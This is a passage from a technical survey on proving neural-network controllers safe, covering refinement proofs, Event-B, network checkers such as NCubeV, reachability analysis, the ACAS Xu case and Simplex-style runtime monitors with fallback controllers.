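Prebet and colleagues did this for their motorway car. Its network outputs scores for braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest score. The envelope has no scores, so they proved that the network-shaped controller refines the envelope if the scores are ignored. The safety proof for the new loop then needed a script of size 8, compared with 84 for the original proof about following another car. The two refinement proofs had scripts of size 143 and 88, so the method saved no writing the first time. But neither the envelope's safety proof nor its analysis of the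 cars' motion had to change.

### Blocked runs and missing progress

A controller that blocks in every state refines any system. It has no runs, so every claim about all of its runs is true, including the claim that they end safely.

Engineers therefore also have to prove that a permitted action always exists. In *CESAR*, Kabra and colleagues make this part of the definition of a control envelope. If $I$ is the invariant and $G_1, G_2, \dots$ are the conditions under which each action is allowed, then

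$$I \rightarrow G_1 \lor G_2 \lor \dots$$

must hold in every state that satisfies the modelling assumptions. Their train meets this requirement because it may always brake.

A model of a network can block, even though the real network returns an output for any input. In the motorway model, the program picks three scores, sets the acceleration and then tests whether that acceleration is safe. If the test fails, the run disappears from the model, whereas a real car without a monitor would carry on and accelerate. The refinement therefore shows that any network whose choices always pass the test is safe. Engineers need tools that analyse the network itself to find out whether a particular network's choices always pass.

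Refinement doesn't carry a liveness proof over to the new controller, because that controller may leave out the run that reached the goal. *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (2020) explains that if A refines B, a proof that some run reaches a goal transfers only from A to B, whereas a safety proof transfers from B to A.

Progress therefore needs its own proof for the new controller. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives separate safety and liveness proofs for a controller from the open-source driving software Autoware. The safety proof shows that each cycle preserves an invariant. The liveness proof constructs a strategy that drives the vehicle to its target, with separate cases for starting speeds below, within and above a given range. If a network replaced the controller and stayed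 within the same safety conditions, the safety proof would still apply, but the liveness proof would not, because the network might not follow that strategy.

### Changing one part of a verified system

In *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, Prebet and Platzer use refinement to change part of a system while keeping its proof. They distinguish three kinds of refinement by what engineers must prove about the surrounding program.

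A global refinement, such as removing one of a controller's options or making a test stricter, holds in every state. If a verified program allows the car to hold its speed when the gap is above 40 metres, engineers can raise the threshold to 45 without knowing the rest of the program, because any gap above 45 is also above 40. KeYmaera X then automatically extends the refinement from the changed test to the whole loop.

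A local refinement holds only under some condition, and engineers have to prove that the condition is true whenever the program reaches the changed part. Prebet and Platzer's example is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its original safety proof used a formula that defines a safe advisory by considering all future times. This formula makes the intention clear but takes too long to evaluate in an aircraft. A second formula divides the situations into cases and is quick to compute, but the two are equivalent only under certain assumptions, for example that some constants are not negative.

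Because of those assumptions, the original verifiers had to transfer the proof to the second formula by hand, which took over 200 proof commands. With a local refinement, the transfer took 16. The main remaining task was to show that the assumptions still hold each time the system checks an advisory, which was easy because the constants never change.

A ghost refinement introduces a new variable, such as a clock. This looks harmless if nothing else in the program uses the variable, but Prebet and Platzer give an example in which it isn't:

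$$?(x = 0);\; x := 1$$

Suppose an engineer adds this to a control loop to record that the controller has started. In the first cycle, $x$ is 0, so the test passes and $x$ becomes 1. In the second cycle, the test fails and the logic discards the run, so the model has no runs longer than one cycle.

This could make a dangerous controller look safe. For example, suppose a controller always holds a speed of 20 metres per second and starts 41 metres behind a car at the same speed. If the lead car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the gap is still 37 metres after one second, when the altered model ends. Without the added test, the cars collide after about three seconds. An engineer who proved the altered model safe and then deleted the "unused" variable would have a proof that did not apply to the real loop.

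Prebet and Platzer's method avoids this by requiring a proof that the old and new programs are equivalent when the final value of the added variable is ignored. An assignment such as $x := 1$ meets this requirement if nothing else uses $x$, but the test does not.

They combine all three kinds in a larger example. A car must stop before some point, and the easiest controller to verify is one that reacts at the exact moment when the car has to start braking. Real software, including a neural network, runs on a clock and may react up to $T$ seconds late. Prebet and Platzer transfer the proof in four steps:

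1. They remove the part of the model in which the car continues past the braking point. This is a global refinement.
2. They add a clock, using a ghost refinement.
3. They make the condition for accelerating stricter. This is a local refinement, which requires the acceleration, braking rate and $T$ to be positive.
4. They replace the instant reaction with a limit of $T$ seconds between decisions. This is also a local refinement, and they have to prove that a car that passed the stricter test cannot reach the braking point before the next decision.

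For a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at 3, the original controller may accelerate until the car is 40 metres from the stopping point. If $T$ is one second, the new controller may start another cycle of acceleration only if the car is more than 74.4 metres away. The fourth step contains most of the reasoning about motion, which covers a single cycle instead of the whole journey.

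The method does not directly apply to a change that adds new behaviour to a safe system. Prebet and Platzer suggest that engineers would have to isolate the new behaviour and prove it safe. This matters when an AI-based controller replaces a manual one, because there will almost always be some state in which a learned controller does something the old one would not. Whether that counts as new behaviour depends on the system that engineers compare it with.

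### Replacing a driver's rule

Suppose a driver accelerates at 3 metres per second squared when the gap is above 60 metres, holds speed from 45 to 60 metres, and brakes at 5 metres per second squared below 45 metres. Engineers want to replace the driver with a network. They use the envelope from the previous section, with the same brakes, car lengths and one-second limit between decisions.

When both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the envelope allows holding speed at gaps above 40 metres and accelerating at gaps above 54.4, so both of these choices are inside it. At 30 metres per second, holding speed requires a gap of more than 68.75 metres (the 63.75 metres between bumpers calculated earlier, plus a car's length), and accelerating requires more than 89.15. The driver's rule was therefore never proven safe at this speed. The driver could still have used it for years without an accident,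 because lead cars rarely brake as hard as they can and the driver's own brakes may be better than the guaranteed minimum. With a gap of 50 metres and brakes that delivered 8 metres per second squared, the driver could hold speed for another second and still stop with 15 metres to spare, but the cars would collide if the brakes delivered only the guaranteed 5.

The engineers could require the network to refine the driver's rule or to refine the envelope. The two requirements give different results:

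| Network's choice | Would the driver do the same? | Does the envelope allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² with a 65 m gap, both cars at 20 m/s | Yes | Yes, the gap exceeds 54.4 m |
| Hold speed with a 42 m gap, both cars at 20 m/s | No, the driver brakes | Yes, the gap exceeds 40 m |
| Hold speed with a 50 m gap, both cars at 30 m/s | Yes | No, the gap must exceed 68.75 m |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² with a 50 m gap, both cars at 20 m/s | No, the driver holds speed | No, the gap must exceed 54.4 m |

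A network required to refine the driver's rule could not hold its speed at a 42-metre gap, which the proof covers, but could hold it at 50 metres when both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, which the proof does not cover. The new controller should therefore refine the envelope rather than the old controller. A network that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared with a 50-metre gap would fail both requirements, though the envelope would allow acceleration of up to about 2.1.

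To keep the driver's rule for slow roads by using a local refinement, the engineers would have to prove that both cars are travelling at the same speed at every decision. If the speeds are always equal, the driver's choices to hold speed or accelerate stay inside the envelope up to about 21.7 metres per second. But the speeds stop being equal as soon as the lead car brakes.

For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres apart, when the lead car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. After one second, the gap is 46 metres and the lead car has slowed to 12 metres per second. The driver's rule depends only on the gap, so the driver still holds speed, but the envelope now allows that only if the gap is more than 56 metres. By the next decision, the gap is 34 metres, and braking at 5 metres per second squared no longer prevents a collision. A controller inside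 the envelope would have braked a second earlier and stopped with 10 metres between the bumpers.

A real driver would probably have seen the brake lights and slowed sooner. The written rule leaves that out, so a network that refined it perfectly could be more dangerous than the driver it replaced.

### Refinement in Event-B

Event-B is another method based on refinement. Engineers have used it in rail, aerospace and medical projects, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025). They start with a very simple model and add detail in steps, proving each time that the more detailed model refines the simpler one.

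An Event-B model, called a machine, consists of variables, invariants and events. Each event has a guard, a condition that must be true for the event to happen. To show that a detailed event refines a simpler one, engineers prove that the detailed event's guard implies the simpler event's guard, so the detailed event can happen only when the simpler one could. They also prove that its effect does not contradict the simpler event's effect. *pyeb* (2025), which presents a Python version of the method, calls this requirement simulation. Finally, they prove that every event preserves the invariants. Event-B users call these tasks proof obligations.

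*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) applies the method to a car that has to pull over and stop at a chosen place on the hard shoulder. In each cycle, a decision module chooses between an AI controller, which normally drives, and a simpler baseline controller.

Three machines describe the final stage, in which the car stops at the target. The first describes only the result of each control cycle. It allows any physically possible change in position and speed after which the car can still brake comfortably before the target. The second separates the AI, the baseline controller and the decision module. The third specifies how the baseline controller cruises and then brakes.

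The proof treats the AI as a black box, so it needs a condition for taking control away from the AI in time. Kobayashi and colleagues derived this condition while trying to complete the proof. The AI may be in control in the next cycle only if the car could accelerate as hard as possible for two cycles and still stop comfortably. The two cycles cover the AI's current action and its next one.

Suppose each cycle lasts one second and the car is travelling at 10 metres per second. It can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and brake comfortably at 2. In two seconds of full acceleration, it would cover 26 metres and reach 16 metres per second. It would then need another 64 metres to stop, so the AI can keep control only if the target is at least 90 metres away.

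In the motorway proof, Prebet and colleagues support the fourth premise by requiring the network to choose only actions inside the envelope. Kobayashi and colleagues instead let the AI choose almost any action and make the decision module responsible for keeping the complete controller safe. However, their model assumes that other cars keep a constant speed, whereas the motorway proof allows for the lead car braking at any time. Their model also leaves out sensor errors, which they suggest covering with extra safety margins.

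Event-B has the same difficulty with liveness as differential refinement logic. *The Unit-B Method* (2018), which proposes a form of refinement that preserves liveness, warns that engineers may make guards stricter to help a safety proof and thereby disable events that the system needs to make progress. *Proof obligations for specification and refinement of liveness properties under weak fairness* proposes two further obligations to prevent this: the refined system must reach a state in which the necessary event can happen, and other events must not disable it again. In the pull-over model, the invariants ensure that the car can still stop at the target, but an AI that stopped well short of it and never moved again would also satisfy them.

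Event-B's usual software, Rodin, proves most obligations automatically, but Kobayashi and colleagues had to prove all of theirs by hand because they needed real numbers for positions and speeds. Real numbers required an extension of the Event-B language, and Rodin's automatic provers are weak with such extensions. KeYmaera X handles real arithmetic and differential equations directly, though its users still have to guide difficult proofs.

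Language models may reduce this work. *Event-B Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses them to divide a list of requirements among refinement steps, write the models, and repair models and proofs that fail. Proof obligations still determine whether each step is correct, so a poor plan should lead to a failed proof rather than a false one. But if a language model mistranslates a requirement, the proof may succeed for the wrong property, so someone still has to compare the formal requirements with the original list.

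## Checking a neural network against the proof

Engineers still have to check whether the trained network always stays inside the envelope. They can analyze the network by itself and determine whether its command is permitted in every state that satisfies the invariant. Or they can skip the envelope, compute the closed loop's reachable set and check whether it contains unsafe states.

### Deriving a condition on the network

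Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer check the network by itself in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts with an envelope that somebody has already proved safe. A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope's program into a formula that compares the values before the controller acts with the values afterwards. The formula is true only if the envelope could have made that change. If $I$ is the invariant, $P$ is this formula and $g(s)$ is the network's command in state $s$, the network has to satisfy

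$$I(s) \rightarrow P(s, g(s))$$

in every state. Software searches for an exception, meaning a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's command is not permitted. If no exception exists, the loop with the network has the same guarantee as the loop with the envelope, for trips of any length. To prove this, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a hybrid program that behaves identically and show that this program refines the envelope.

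Their main example is a simple cruise controller behind a car that travels at constant speed. Let $p$ be the gap, $c$ the speed at which the car is closing it, $B$ the hardest braking and $T$ the longest time between decisions. The invariant requires $p$ to be positive and at least $c^2/2B$, the distance needed to brake. Full braking is always permitted, but the network may hold its speed only if

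$$p - cT > \frac{c^2}{2B}$$

The example sets $B$ to 100 and $T$ to 0.1. If the units are metres and seconds, $B$ is about ten times the braking of a real car, so the example demonstrates the method rather than a usable controller. With a gap of 10 and a closing speed of 40, the car needs a distance of 8 to brake, so the invariant holds. Holding speed for one cycle would reduce the gap to 6, which is too short to brake in. A network that outputs zero acceleration in this state therefore fails the check, even if its outputs are safe in every other state.

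### Handling curved conditions

Many network checkers can't handle the squared speed in this condition because they accept only linear conditions, which multiply variables by constants and add the results. They also require a fixed layout, whereas an envelope can combine many alternatives with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm called Mosaic and a tool called NCubeV (or N³V) that runs it on top of an existing linear checker.

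The algorithm first encloses each curve between straight lines. A crude version might treat the braking distance as 12.5 for all closing speeds up to 50, and as 50 for speeds from 50 to 100. At a closing speed of 40, it can prove that a gap of 12.5 is enough, but it cannot determine whether a gap of 10 is enough, even though only 8 is needed.

Next, Mosaic divides the possible inputs into pieces that do not overlap and lists the forbidden outputs for each piece, so the linear checker has to examine each piece only once. In one collision-avoidance problem, Mosaic produced about 19,000 cases, whereas writing out every combination of conditions separately could have produced up to 39 trillion.

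Finally, the algorithm compares each suspected exception with the original curved condition. This is feasible because each unit of the network (a ReLU unit) outputs either its total or zero. In a region where no unit switches between the two, the whole network is a single linear function of its inputs. The last check therefore involves only the cruise controller's two inputs rather than its hundreds of units. For one cruise network, NCubeV discarded 1,889 suspected regions this way. Teuber and colleagues prove that the algorithm reports a network as unsafe if and only if a real exception exists.

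### What NCubeV found

For the cruise problem, Teuber and colleagues trained one network with two layers of 64 units and another with four. The analyses took 47 to 300 seconds. In the larger network, about 3% of inputs led to unsafe actions, and a simulated run from one of the regions NCubeV identified ended in a crash. They then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs inside those regions. After two rounds, the network was safe except at gaps below 0.08, where they suggest a backup controller that brakes. Six general-purpose solvers gave no answer for either version of this network, some after 12 hours.

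NCubeV checked gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200, and the theorem's guarantee covers only runs that stay within those ranges.

A second case study used neural networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has six layers of 45 units, and the previous advisory determines which network applies. The unsafe state is a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe, and considered only intruders in level flight.

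| Previous advisory | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 minutes |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 minutes |
| Six advisories to climb or descend at a given rate | All unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

In one exception, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network then advised the pilot to descend at that rate, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. NCubeV found between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions in each of the six failing networks. The two safe results hold only for an intruder flying level, since a less complete search found exceptions for both networks when the intruder was climbing or descending. The safe results also don't cover the advisory "clear of conflict", which tells the pilot that no manoeuvre is needed.

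The third case study, an airship steering around obstacles in gusty wind, shows why a good test record can mislead. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew the airship for 30,000 steps without a crash. NCubeV then took 4.1 hours to show that the network could choose unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The tests missed this fault because the simulator drew gusts at random, and the sequences that exposed it were extremely rare.

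### Calculating what the loop can reach

Without a proven envelope, engineers can calculate the reachable set of the closed loop. They start with a set of states, find every command the network could give in those states, apply those commands to the plant, and repeat for each control cycle. The calculated set contains the real one and is usually larger, so if it includes no unsafe states, the loop is safe for the period covered.

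A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how this works and what goes wrong. Suppose a car is $x$ metres further back than its desired gap, and the network sets the speed $u$ at which the car closes that distance:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x - 2), \qquad u = h_1 - h_2$$

The car closes a distance of $x$ metres at $u$ metres per second, where $u$ equals $x$ when $x$ is between 0 and 2, and equals 2 when $x$ is larger. The network acts every half second, so the next distance is $x - 0.5u$. The safety property is that $x$ stays above zero.

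Suppose $x$ starts between 1 and 4. The simplest method, interval propagation, keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. It puts $h_1$ between 1 and 4, and $h_2$ between 0 and 2. It therefore puts $u$ between 1 − 2 = −1 and 4 − 0 = 4, but $u$ is actually always between 1 and 2. The lower bound of −1 combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, although no single value of $x$ produces both.

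The plant adds another error of the same kind. The method combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, which gives 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, and the longest distance with the lowest speed, which gives 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. The real range after half a second is 0.5 to 3. Each cycle starts from the inflated range of the one before, so the errors accumulate:

| Time | Real range of $x$ | Range from interval propagation |
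|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 to 3 | −1 to 4.5 |
| 1 s | 0.25 to 2 | −3.25 to 5.75 |
| 1.5 s | 0.125 to 1 | −6.125 to 7.625 |

The real range shrinks, while the calculated range becomes more than four times as wide. The car is safe, but the method cannot prove it and raises a false alarm in the first cycle.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) describes two remedies. One is to split the starting set. Splitting the range from 1 to 4 into six half-metre pieces gives a range of 0.25 to 3.25 after the first cycle, which is enough to show that the car is safe at that point. The other is to keep track of how the command depends on the state. When $x$ is between 1 and 2, the second unit is off and $u$ equals $x$, so the next distance is exactly half the present one. When $x$ is between 2 and 4, both units are on and $u$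 is 2. Together, these formulas give the exact range of 0.5 to 3.

Both remedies need much more computation in larger systems. Splitting each of six state variables into ten pieces gives a million starting sets, and each additional unit can double the number of on–off combinations. Everett and colleagues therefore bound the whole network's output between two linear formulas, which is less exact but fast, and split the starting set only as far as they need to.

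### Turning a network into a hybrid system

Some networks use smooth units instead of ReLU units. A sigmoid unit converts its total $z$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Such a network has no regions in which it is exactly linear. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, found a way to analyse it with tools that engineers had already built for hybrid systems. They use the fact that the sigmoid solves a simple differential equation. If $y(t) = \sigma(tz)$, then

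$$\dot y = z\,y\,(1 - y), \qquad y(0) = 0.5$$

and at $t = 1$ the value of $y$ is exactly $\sigma(z)$. For example, if the total is 2, $y$ starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.88. The time $t$ is artificial and has nothing to do with the plant's clock.

Each layer of the network becomes a mode in which all its units follow this equation for one unit of artificial time. The system then switches to the next mode, where the outputs of the previous layer determine the new totals. This makes the network a hybrid system like the plant, so an existing tool can calculate the reachable set of the two together.

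Ivanov and colleagues tried this on a standard learning problem, in which a car with a weak engine must first back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Their network had two layers of 16 units. They split the range of starting positions into 13 pieces and proved for 12 of them that the car would reach the top with a score of at least 90. Each proof took between 8 and 24 minutes. In the remaining piece, they found a starting position from which the car scored only 88.

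In their second example, a network replaced a model predictive controller for a small drone by imitating it. They proved that the drone would stay within 32 centimetres of its planned path for 30 control steps, which kept it clear of the obstacles. The starting positions covered a square only 10 centimetres wide, yet checking its 16 pieces took about seven and a half hours of computing in total. The network chose among eight fixed commands, so the tool had to follow every possible sequence of choices.

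### What current tools can solve

Developers of reachability tools compare them every year on a shared set of problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, for four tools and 12 problems. The networks in these problems have at most five hidden layers and a thousand units.

| Problem | Hidden layers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 units | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
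| Steering a simple vehicle to a target | 1 × 500 | 10 s | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Drone holding its height | 3 × 64 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not decide |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 × 64 | 6 s | CORA proved it in 412 s and CROWN-Reach in 135 s; JuliaReach could not |
| Same robot, trained on sets of states | 2 × 64 | 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
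| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

The cruise-control problem, with the two braking cars from the beginning of this account, is now easy. The size of the network is a poor guide to difficulty. In the docking problem, the speed limit is a nonlinear function of distance, and the calculated set grows until it is useless, although simulated runs look stable. In another problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart by issuing 50 commands a second for ten seconds. CORA solved it only after shrinking the starting range of every variable to 40% of its original width.

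The robot results suggest that engineers can make a network easier to verify by training it differently. Ordinary training updates a network using single states. The second robot's network learned from sets of nearby states, and CORA then needed about 2 seconds to verify it instead of nearly 7 minutes.

A tool's result also depends on how it models the control loop. One of the four, immrax, models the network as updating its command continuously rather than at fixed intervals. On a single-pendulum problem, the other three tools proved the property, while immrax found a run that violated it. Both results are correct for their models, but the problem specifies fixed intervals.

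Sasaki and colleagues found that the set of solved problems had hardly changed since 2025. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut the time for one pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14.

### ACAS Xu: replacing tables with networks

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is an example of what these checks can find when engineers replace a real controller. Its original controller is a set of tables that designers calculated in advance. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each possible previous advisory, each covering nearly 90 million situations. Each entry gives the expected cost of five options: do nothing, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left, or turn strongly right. The system chooses the option with the lowest cost.

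The tables take up about 2 gigabytes, too much for existing aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training 45 small networks, each with six layers of 50 units, to approximate the costs. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Claviere, Asselin and colleagues, 2020), the networks need only 2.4 megabytes and run slightly faster than the tables. In simulated encounters, they performed as well as the tables.

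Boniol and colleagues compared the advisories of five of the networks with those in the tables. Where the table's advisory was to do nothing, the networks matched it in 92% to 99% of situations. Where it was to turn, they matched it in only 57% to 70%. An average over all situations hides the lower figures, because doing nothing is by far the most common advisory. A mismatch is not necessarily dangerous, since a weak left turn may avoid a collision as well as a strong one. But the networks are not equivalent to the tables, so their safety needs a separate argument.

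Researchers first tried to make that argument from the networks alone. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a solver that checks whether a network gives the right scores throughout a region of inputs, with the ACAS Xu networks as its case study. A typical property is that the network advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Such properties are worth checking, but Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that proving them does not prove that the aircraft stay apart. The turn may be too late, or the advisory may change a second later. A property derived from an envelope and its invariant would avoid this problem, because the proof already accounts for everything that happens afterwards.

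Claviere and colleagues analysed the closed loop, assuming that the intruder flies straight and both aircraft keep a constant speed. They could not prove the system safe when they treated all the starting positions as a single set, so they divided the positions into 198,764 small sets and split the difficult ones further. This proved safety for 90.3% of the starting region. The remaining 9.7% could have contained real collisions or only false alarms.

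Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They changed the system slightly by rounding each state to a grid before the network receives it, which leaves finitely many inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one. Starting from every state in which the aircraft are within 500 feet, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept only the states in which the network would have given the required advisory, and repeated the step. If this leads back to a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (about 18.5 kilometres), where the system is not yet active, they have found a complete path to a collision. If every path ends before reaching such a state, the rounded system is safe.

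They found such paths. With a finer grid, they also found cases where the original networks, without any rounding, let the aircraft collide. These collisions occurred even under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an intruder that never turns, and an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe.

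So the networks passed a test in simulation and still allowed collisions. The compression may not have caused them, because the tables might fail from the same positions. To find out, engineers would have to run the tables from each starting position that led to a collision. If the tables avoid the collision, the networks are less safe from that position; otherwise, the fault was already in the old controller.

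Boniol and colleagues avoid the question by compressing the tables exactly. They store the advisories as binary decision diagrams, which are chains of yes-or-no tests that merge wherever different paths lead to the same result. The compressed controller gives the same advisory as the table in every listed situation, so it preserves the old behaviour, including any faults. This is possible only because the old controller was a finite table, which a human driver or pilot doesn't have.

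### Choosing between the two methods

| | Checking the network against an envelope | Calculating the reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Unlimited | Fixed in advance, from 0.4 to 40 seconds in the 2026 competition |
| Earlier proof needed | Yes, of the envelope and its invariant | No, but the tool needs a model of the plant |
| Largest network solved in these studies | 270 units | 500 units, in a single layer |
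| False alarms | None about the condition, if the tool is exact | Frequent, because the calculated set is too large |
| After retraining | Repeat the check of the network | Repeat the whole calculation |

Teuber and colleagues compared the methods on one of their cruise networks. They ran four reachability tools on 0.009% of the states that NCubeV had covered. Only NNV proved anything, taking 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for a tenth of a second. NCubeV took 124 seconds to prove safety for all the states over an unlimited period. The developers of NCubeV chose this problem and ran the other tools themselves, so the margin may be smaller on other problems. But the difference in the period covered comes from the methods, not from how well the tools were tuned.

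The envelope method is therefore the better choice when a suitable envelope exists, particularly if engineers expect to retrain the network. Nobody has proved an envelope for many plants, but reachability can still give a useful result for a short manoeuvre, such as a landing or an emergency stop, that begins in a narrow range of states and ends at a known time.

A failed check also means something different in each method. When NCubeV reports an exception, the network does choose a forbidden action in that state. But the loop may never enter that state, because the network would have braked earlier, or the envelope may be stricter than necessary. When a reachability tool's calculated set overlaps the unsafe states, real runs may never reach the overlap. In both cases, engineers can simulate the loop from the suspicious states. A simulated collision confirms the problem, whereas a safe run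 rules it out only for that starting state.

### Checking the code around the network

With either method, a property proved for the network can fail in the complete controller, because other code prepares the network's inputs and converts its outputs into commands. In ACAS Xu, this code turns the positions of two aircraft into a distance and angles, then picks the advisory with the lowest score. In the vertical system used in the 2026 competition, it picks the one with the highest score. If a programmer reused the selection code from one system in the other, the aircraft would follow the worst advisory, even though every proof about the networks' scores would still be correct. Another competition problem requires the software to subtract 10 from the network's output before using it as a command.

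Engineers can cover this code with contracts, which state what must be true before a piece of code runs and what it guarantees afterwards. The contract for the whole controller can come directly from the envelope. It guarantees that the controller issues a permitted command if the state satisfies the invariant when the controller starts. Each part also has its own contract. The input code guarantees that the numbers passed to the network describe the actual state in the right units and order. The network's contract is the condition that a tool such as NCubeV has proved. The output code guarantees that the command sent to the brakes is the one indicated by the network's scores.

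A program verifier can check the ordinary code against its contracts, and engineers then only have to show that the separate contracts together imply the whole controller's contract. Because the contracts are separate, engineers who retrain the network have to repeat only its check. If they replace the radar with one that reports distance in feet, the network's proof still holds, but the input code no longer meets its contract until someone adds a unit conversion.

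## Monitoring the new controller and falling back to the old one

If a check finds exceptions that retraining does not remove, or the network is too large for any current tool to check, engineers can leave the network unproven and use a runtime monitor. The monitor compares each command with the set of safe actions before the command reaches the brakes. If the command is not in the set, a trusted fallback controller, often the one the network was meant to replace, acts instead. The network, monitor and fallback together form one controller that stays inside the envelope, so the safety proof still carries over by refinement.

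### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for monitoring a new controller and falling back to an old one is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues proposed in 1994 so that engineers could safely try out new controllers. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: an unverified advanced controller, a simpler verified baseline controller, and logic that switches between them.

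The switching depends on the recoverable region $R$, which contains the states from which the baseline controller can keep the plant safe. In each cycle, the logic calculates every state that the plant could reach by the next cycle if it carried out the advanced controller's command $u$ in the present state $s$. The advanced controller keeps control only if

$$\mathrm{Reach}_T(s, u) \subseteq R$$

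The plant therefore never leaves $R$, and the baseline controller can always take over successfully.

This condition can force a switch even when there is no immediate danger. Suppose the motorway car and the car ahead are 45 metres apart, both travelling at 20 metres per second, and the network commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. Accelerating requires a gap of at least 54.4 metres, so the logic switches at once.

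In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system for a balancing pendulum, with a neural network as the advanced controller and a linear law as the baseline. Their monitor computes an index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. The linear law takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1, which stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly. To save computing time, the monitor checks the present state rather than the predicted one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could therefore carry the pendulum beyond recovery, though this never happened in their tests.

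The monitor also has to keep working when the network's software fails. Nesti and colleagues ran the network in one virtual machine and the monitor and fallback in another, on the same chip. The system switched to the fallback if the network's command was late. They used the same separation on a small rover, where the monitor limited the speed near obstacles. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover still finished its course without a collision.

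### Deriving the monitor from the proof

A Simplex monitor depends on a correct recoverable region, and an engineer who works the region out by hand may get it wrong. ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016, instead derives the monitor from a verified model. NCubeV uses a ModelPlex formula to check a network in every state before use. A runtime monitor evaluates such a formula for one state and one command at a time, which takes little arithmetic regardless of the network's size.

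Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, show how this works for a robot that must not hit an obstacle. The robot is at distance $d$ from the obstacle, sets its speed $v$ directly, has a top speed of $V$, and acts at least once every $T$ seconds. Its control envelope is

$$\big(?(d \ge TV);\ v := *;\ ?(0 \le v \le V)\big)\ \cup\ (v := 0)$$

so it may drive at any speed if it has room for a full cycle at top speed, and it may always stop. Now let $v^+$ be the speed that an untrusted controller proposes. The envelope permits this speed if at least one of its runs produces it, which is the formula $\langle \mathit{envelope} \rangle (v = v^+)$. ModelPlex works through the program and replaces each step with its effect. The choice becomes "or", and the tests become conditions. Apart from some conditions on clocks and constants, the result is

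$$(d \ge TV \land 0 \le v^+ \le V)\ \lor\ v^+ = 0$$

The real robot had a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a cycle of up to 0.22 seconds, so $TV$ is 5.5 centimetres. The monitor accepts any speed up to the maximum when the robot is 8 centimetres from the obstacle, but only a stop when it is 5 centimetres away.

KeYmaera X proves each step of the derivation, so the monitor cannot accept a command that the envelope forbids. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) obtains monitors with a simple rewrite of the envelope's program, provided the program contains no loops, differential equations or quantifiers.

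*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out another difference from Simplex, which is that ModelPlex can also check whether the plant behaves as the model predicts. For the robot, a distance reading $d^+$ taken $t$ seconds after the last decision must satisfy

$$d^+ \ge v\,(T - t)$$

A robot moving at 25 centimetres per second must still be 3 centimetres from the obstacle after 0.1 seconds. If somebody has pushed the obstacle towards the robot and the reading is 2 centimetres, the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor checks during operation whether the robot and its surroundings still behave as the model assumes, which a proof about the network cannot do. But Bohrer and colleagues do not guarantee safety after such an alarm, because the proof that the fallback is safe relies on the same model.

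### Replacing a rejected command

VeriPhy takes a verified model and an untrusted controller and produces machine code that replaces any command the monitor rejects with the fallback's command. Because computers round numbers, the code stores each value as an interval that contains the true one. A comparison can therefore be true, false or unknown, and the code treats "unknown" as a rejection. Bohrer and colleagues tested VeriPhy on a robot with a deliberately faulty controller that sped up near an obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with 2.6 centimetres to spare.

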